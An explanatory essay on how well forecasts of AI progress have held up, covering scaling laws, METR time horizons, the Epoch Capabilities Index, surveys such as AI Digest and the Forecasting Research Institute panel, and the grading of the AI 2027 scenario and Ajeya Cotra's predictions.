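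New methods continued to matter in the following year. Steinhardt made a rough estimate of where 18 points of the next rise in MATH scores came from, when a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced Minerva as the record-holder:

| Change from Minerva to GPT-4 | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Training on correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| A larger model | +5 |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | +4 |
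| More training data | +2 |
| Less specifically mathematical data | −1 |

OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4, so these numbers are partly guesses. If they are about right, nearly half of the gain came from one technique. Steinhardt had expected better step-by-step reasoning to help, but mainly through prompting rather than extra training.

The explanation doesn't apply to MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4% after seeing five example questions, with no special step-by-step method. Steinhardt attributed most of that gain to scale, meaning a larger model, more data and more computing power.

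### Rising spending

Scores tend to rise with computing power, so forecasters who expected companies to spend little on training would have expected less progress. In the Persuasion Tournament, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted that the largest run would pass $1 billion by 2025.

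Participants who gave low estimates argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that the current growth couldn't last, and that large companies were cutting costs. The experts started with much higher estimates but lowered them after discussion, which probably made their forecasts worse.

Spending explains the scores of 2023 better than those of 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record in June 2022, was a quarter of the size of the company's Gopher model. DeepMind trained both with about the same amount of computing power but gave Chinchilla much more text, and Chinchilla scored 7.5 points higher. A forecaster who had known exactly how much DeepMind would spend could still have failed to predict the improvement.

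### Tests that are hard for people

Forecasters may also have judged the tests by how difficult they are for people. Most adults with a degree would get well under half of the MATH problems right, so a score of 50% seems remarkable. MMLU looks even harder, since no one person knows law, medicine, physics and 54 other subjects. But language models are trained on a vast amount of text about all of them, and broad knowledge is one of the easier things for a model to acquire.

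The benchmark of altered pictures in Steinhardt's contest fits this explanation. People hardly notice the alterations, yet they can make a program mistake one object for another, and this was the only one of the four benchmarks on which AI did worse than forecast. The video benchmark fits less well, because people easily recognise everyday actions and AI still did slightly better than forecast.

Forecasts of AI performance on QuALITY, a test on which people do well if they have time to read the text, erred in both directions. AI did better than most participants in the Persuasion Tournament expected. On Metaculus, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked for a score on only the harder questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. Metaculus lists a community forecast of 80.6 and a result of 69.7, so those forecasters were too optimistic.

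Few of the forecasters published their reasons, so it is hard to know how many were judging by how hard the problems are for people. Steinhardt, one of the few who did, wrote in 2021 that he would be "pretty impressed" by a model that solved more than half of the MATH problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. By July 2022, he was using trends and lists of likely improvements to forecast such scores.

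## Do trends in computing power and test scores predict milestones better than judgement?

Extending past trends has a fairly good record against human judgement. In the Persuasion Tournament, even the median forecasts of the superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue, and Hiroshi Yamashita predicted the Go milestone to within two years by fitting a line to the strength of past programs. But the method needs an existing trend, and the MATH benchmark had almost none in 2021. Since then, forecasters have relied mainly on trends in computing power, in the length of tasks AI can do, and in combined benchmark scores.

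### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls as a power law in computing power, provided that the model and its training data grow too:

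L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The estimates are 1.69 for E, 406.4 for A, 410.7 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

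This formula predicts a model's error but not how much a lower error will raise its exam scores, as two of DeepMind's own models show. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives errors of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 3%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.5 points higher on the MMLU exam.

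To predict when AI will be able to do a task, a forecaster therefore has to know how low a model's text-prediction error must go and when somebody will pay for a model that good. New methods can also change these estimates, as Minerva's step-by-step reasoning did on MATH. Sarma and colleagues reasonably count scaling laws among the inputs to AI forecasts that carry "genuine predictive signal", but that signal is about how well models predict text.

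### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) made it seem especially hard to infer a model's abilities from its prediction error. It listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In the GPT-3 family, for example, scores on short arithmetic problems stayed near zero until the models reached about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. If abilities arrive this suddenly, they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

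Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. A sum with one wrong digit gets no credit, so a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, any mistake spoils the answer, and the steps are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten steps right |
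|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a problem takes ten steps and every step must be right, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% lifts the success rate from about 11% to 60%. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets 60% of steps right has a 74% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 such problems, so it would probably appear to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked gradual.

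The jumps still matter to forecasters because most milestones are all-or-nothing. One false step in an Olympiad proof, for example, may lose the medal. But forecasters can predict some jumps by measuring performance on the individual steps. Scoring also may not explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several benchmarks, models stayed at chance level until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

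### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to relate to work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of software and research tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times is the length of the task.
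2. Each AI attempts every task about eight times.
3. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the AI's time horizon.

The first version had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The people who attempted the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average, and their attempts added up to 2,529 hours.

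The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented AI with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. It would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found gaps of about that size in real systems.

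A 12-hour horizon refers to a job that would take a person 12 hours, and the AI may finish it much faster. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, the figure doesn't mean that an AI can work unattended for 12 hours.

### Which doubling time?

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks. The answer depends heavily on where the line starts:

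| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks also made recent progress look faster, although the AI systems were mostly the same. METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4 and rose by 55% for the newer GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

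Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

These differences soon become large. METR's January table put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. After *m* months, a horizon that doubles every *d* months is

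320 × 2^(m/d) minutes

With *m* = 12, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a four-month one multiplies it by 8:

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17.5 hours | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 43 hours | July 2027 |
| 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

Extending the trend still requires judgement to choose a row. A longer series is less sensitive to a few unusual models, but a shorter one is better if the pace of progress has changed.

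The measurements so far don't settle which row is right. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours in METR's data file as of October 2026, after corrections. Three months of growth from there would give about 7, 8 or 10 hours, depending on the doubling time. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours includes all three values. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't check the figures for November 2026 either.

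The horizons at 80% success grew much less over the same months. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 two months later, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon only rose from 66 to 70 minutes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that two doublings, or 14 months at the old pace, would let AI do at 80% success what it then did at 50%. He assumed that the 50% horizon was four times as long as the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is ten times as long, so the 80% horizon would have to double more than three times to reach the current 50% horizon, although both figures are uncertain.

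Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the time horizon at near-perfect reliability is much shorter and much less certain, and that METR's tasks are mostly software and research engineering.

### Are longer tasks harder by the same amount?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a model that allows the increase in difficulty to vary with task length. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute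 to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it affects the recent part of the trend less.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's general ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. This supports the trend as evidence of growing ability, but makes the minutes attached to it less trustworthy. There is no particular reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the current set. A month-long project might be much harder than METR's line implies, or barely harder than a week-long one.

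### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress before models reach its ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

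A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1 and the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 73%.

Models that have taken several tests link the benchmarks together. GPT-2 would score zero on a test of research mathematics, and a modern model would get nearly everything right on an old test of common sense, so neither test is useful for comparing the two. But models from the years between share some tests with each of them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted their estimates of each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

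The formula contains no dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose in a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues tested the line by fitting it only to models released before September 2024 and extending it. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult cutoff, just before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The result is encouraging, but it is one test covering one year, and they ran it after they knew what had happened. When they included sparse data from before 2023, the line was flatter and the underestimate was larger.

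They also converted capability into METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models to find the relationship and the rest to check it. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. By their formula, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. (Their main text gives five months, but their footnote and the arithmetic give four.) Extending the line to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, which converts to about 1,900 hours, almost a working year. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate, based on the slower trend since 2019, was that AI would reach a horizon of one working month only in mid-2029.

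Epoch AI publishes the index in larger units. It estimates that scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or, on later data, by 14 a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so someone who added 15 points a year would have predicted a score of 166 for September 2026. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 that month. This prediction would have been more accurate than most of the human forecasts of language models in 2022, but a score on this index is not a milestone, and a forecaster still has to judge which tasks a model at 167 can do.

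### When the line bends

Extrapolation fails if the rate of progress changes. Ho and colleagues found that the best fit to their data had a bend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Anyone who kept using the old rate would have been about half a year behind after one year. Such a bend is hard to spot in time. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

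METR may have found another change in the trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on an investigation inside Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain.

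Outsiders had good reason to miss this acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that public models alone could be read as showing a single step up with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Judgement did little better than extending a straight line. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

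The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Another extrapolation failed within months. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict the time horizon of AI systems that answer without writing out any reasoning. Their median prediction was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra was near the ceiling of the tests, but even the lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, is above the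 7 minutes predicted for more than a year later.

The maximum possible score on a test can cause the opposite error, a forecast of too much progress. For example, a straight line through the MATH scores of mid-2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. An S-shaped curve stays below 100%, but it is hard to fit while every model still scores near zero, because a small change in its slope then moves the predicted date of a 50% score by years.

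### Continued scaling or a slowdown from 2027?

Progress could also slow because companies can't keep increasing what they put into it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing power:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

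If growth in computing power halves, the doubling time for AI's time horizon would rise from four months to eight. Starting from 43 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in the summer of 2030 instead of the autumn of 2028. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending to 2030 and found that a slowdown delays longer horizons and higher success rates the most, because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

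Their formula has no separate term for better algorithms, which makes sense if researchers need ever more computing power to discover them. It implies that progress would stop if the computing power used for training stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that capabilities would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the current pace. The data don't show which is closer to the truth, because Ho and colleagues' estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and depends on just three families of Meta's Llama models.

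Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One argument for this is that companies can't keep raising the share of their computing power that they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Raising that share is partly how they improved their models quickly after 2024. A company can go from 1% to 50% only once, and afterwards its computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as its total. Larger data centres also take longer to plan and build.

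Some evidence suggests that progress on real work is already slower than the trends imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. However, this is a short period, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found an acceleration.

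The case for continued scaling depends mostly on that acceleration. If AI now does enough research to speed up its own development, better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computing power. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. METR looked ahead only to late 2027, so its conclusion doesn't rule out most of the slowdown Ord expects.

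## How accurate have forecasts made since 2025 been?

Forecasters in 2025 knew how badly people had underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, and they had several years of scores to extrapolate. Their accuracy varied greatly by group. People who followed AI closely and volunteered for an online survey predicted most benchmark scores roughly correctly a year ahead, while a panel of prominent experts again underestimated progress.

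### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In December 2024, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the 421 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The median date in AI Impacts' survey of researchers that month was 2042, so AI Digest's forecasters were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress.

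These were their median forecasts:

| Question | Value at the time | After o3 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
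| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | – | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst miss was on Cybench, where they still predicted more than half of the rise in the score (27 of 47 points). On SWE-bench Verified, they expected the score to rise about 16 points from o3's, but it rose 9.

The "After o3" column matters because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while people were still answering. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it. So about two-thirds of the forecasters could have known about more than half of the eventual rise on FrontierMath. The forecast of 40% is still good, but less impressive than if everyone had been forecasting from a score of 2%.

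The RE-Bench result is also uncertain. It covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks other companies' newest models might have scored higher.

A few dozen people explained their answers. On Cybench, some said the tasks looked hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected companies to work hard on a benchmark featured in their announcements, and thought scores would soon approach the ceiling. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that they had led to wrong forecasts. It doubted that faulty questions explained the error, because the estimates it had seen were that only 5 to 10% of the questions were faulty.

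### Revenue and risk

Annualised revenue here means December's revenue multiplied by twelve. The forecasters expected it to grow by a factor of 3.4. But the starting figure AI Digest gave them used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and growth by a factor of 3.4 from there would have given about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

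The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy. The largest error, on weapons, came from people who didn't expect models to give non-experts much help in making them.

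Forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI Futures Project suggested that good benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on course for such machines in 2030, the forecasters' median date, but this doesn't follow if people who expected them later forecast the benchmarks just as well. Someone can expect high scores and still think general AI is decades away if they doubt that the benchmarks measure most of the abilities it requires.

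### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario its members wrote with Scott Alexander. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes how AI companies might automate programming and then build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for general AI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they expected that events would probably run slower than the scenario.

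In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of events with the pace it had predicted. At 50% of the predicted pace, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take 24 months. The graders combined the results within each subject, such as computing power or revenue, and then across subjects. Depending on the method, this gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace for 2025, which they summarised as about 65%.

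At that pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and the scenario would end in mid-2029.

The clearest miss in AI 2027 was its forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached only 74.5%. The forecast for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than AI 2027 predicted.

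The overall figure depends on several choices by the graders:

- **Averaging:** if every prediction counted equally, the average pace would be 75% and the median 84%. The graders rejected this because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.
- **A mistake in a graph:** METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally shown. They later found an error in that graph, and against a corrected line the pace was 104%.
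- **A changed starting point:** they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Lowering that estimate put the scenario further behind schedule, even without any slowdown.

The authors have an obvious interest in the result, but in at least one case they chose a less flattering number, 65% instead of the 75% average. They also published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet, so critics can repeat the calculation.

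Many of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were correct. AI agents looked impressive in demonstrations, made embarrassing mistakes and struggled to find users outside programming. The authors admit that some of these predictions were easy because they were already true when the scenario appeared. They expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but later estimated the lead at no more than two months.

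In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may come from a change in grading, because the graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench Verified. But the project also had other evidence of faster progress. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had reported that AI was improving at programming faster than the forecasters expected.

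The August grading also lists failed predictions that have little to do with AI's abilities. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which apparently had not happened. The authors also judged that the leading American companies weren't secure enough against hackers. Their largest numerical error was overestimating public concern, as AI Digest's forecasters also had.

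Then the error changed direction on an important measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's November report on Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up its own development. METR had found progress 1.9 times as fast as before and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, which gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

A speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. Even with the most aggressive settings, its authors' newer mathematical model, last updated in August, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

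The size of the model's error depends on METR's figures, which are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. If 80% of the gain came from AI, the figure to compare with the model would be 1.24 instead of 1.7.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in AI Digest's survey. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimated revenue. She made her FrontierMath forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3's score.

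In January 2026 she published new forecasts for the end of that year. She predicted a score of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by adding about a year's growth to the record at the time, 154. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, close to that projection. Her forecast of $110 billion for the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI looks too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

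In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. The longest at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued. About a month later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast now seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

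She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few long tasks. But Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

Both numbers may prove impossible to score, because METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours. Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much for very long jobs, because a month of programming usually consists of smaller pieces that several people can do at once. An AI that reliably did two-week tasks might therefore also manage projects lasting years, and its time horizon would suddenly become enormous without much change in its abilities.

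### Ten tasks

Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. She reviewed them on 13 August with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, which didn't always agree. Her verdicts in Planned Obsolescence were:

| Area | Task at 80% | Verdict | Task at 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player | Not yet |
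| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

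Cotra's forecast about a journal paper shows that even a careful forecaster can leave her meaning unclear. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof-checking software had confirmed them. Cotra said on X that AI had achieved the task, which she had given a 20% chance. Several people replied that AI couldn't yet explain its work well enough to write a publishable paper alone. She had been thinking mostly about the mathematics, so she concluded that AI had done the task "in spirit". She added that AI might write too poorly to do the strict version until the end of the year.

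The strict reading seems better because she had asked for AI to write a paper from scratch. Judging the forecast by its spirit lets the forecaster decide afterwards which part of its wording mattered.

Cotra felt that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that five of the ten tasks should be done by 31 December. At an even pace, about three would be done by 13 August, when 60% of the period had passed. Three were done or probably done by then, which is on schedule. Counting the mathematics paper task, whose outcome is disputed, would make it four, a third more than expected, so her impression of faster progress depends largely on that task.

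She warns that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. She found no clear case of AI planning a party from start to finish, though that doesn't look much harder than proving a new theorem.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

Cotra and most of AI Digest's forecasters volunteered because they were already interested in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted a broader range of opinion and chose its experts by their standing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, which the institute began in June 2025 and plans to continue for three years.

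Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on the second survey, of 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank staff, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Over half of the computer scientists on the panel are professors, mostly at leading universities. Participants also explain their answers, and had written 1.7 million words by the end of the third survey.

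The institute surveys the same people repeatedly to see whether they change their minds, whereas AI Impacts mostly reached different researchers each time. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its participants how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the panel, after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed what people were asked to predict in one question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that an institute blog post left out important detail about when superforecasters expected AI to beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that question, but the panel's full reports are still worth checking.

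Most of the panel's near-term forecasts that can be checked were too low:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030 | 33% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
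| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of problems from programming contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equalled the experts' median forecast for 2030. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. The organisers of the benchmark keep changing its problems, so scores on different sets aren't strictly comparable.

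The time-horizon forecast is the most informative because it shows which trend people expected to continue. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, as it had on average since 2019. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours.

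On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The model already existed when the survey opened, so the forecasters had started from an outdated figure, as had those who started from OpenAI's August revenue.

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd, who sits on the panel, believes that nearly everyone underestimated progress, including himself. In 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

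He blames two mistakes. He had placed many of his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster one continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which the improvement that lifts one model from 2% to 4% would lift another from 10% to about 18%. Forecasts that add the same few points each year will therefore be far too low once scores start to climb.

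The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2027. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers, the median date for a feat of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, though Todd notes that checking it could take years. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If either proof stands, the survey's median date was nearly three decades too late.

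Todd published his comparison in October 2026, before any forecast for December could prove too high, so it over-represents forecasts that were too low. He suspects that his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year will prove too high.

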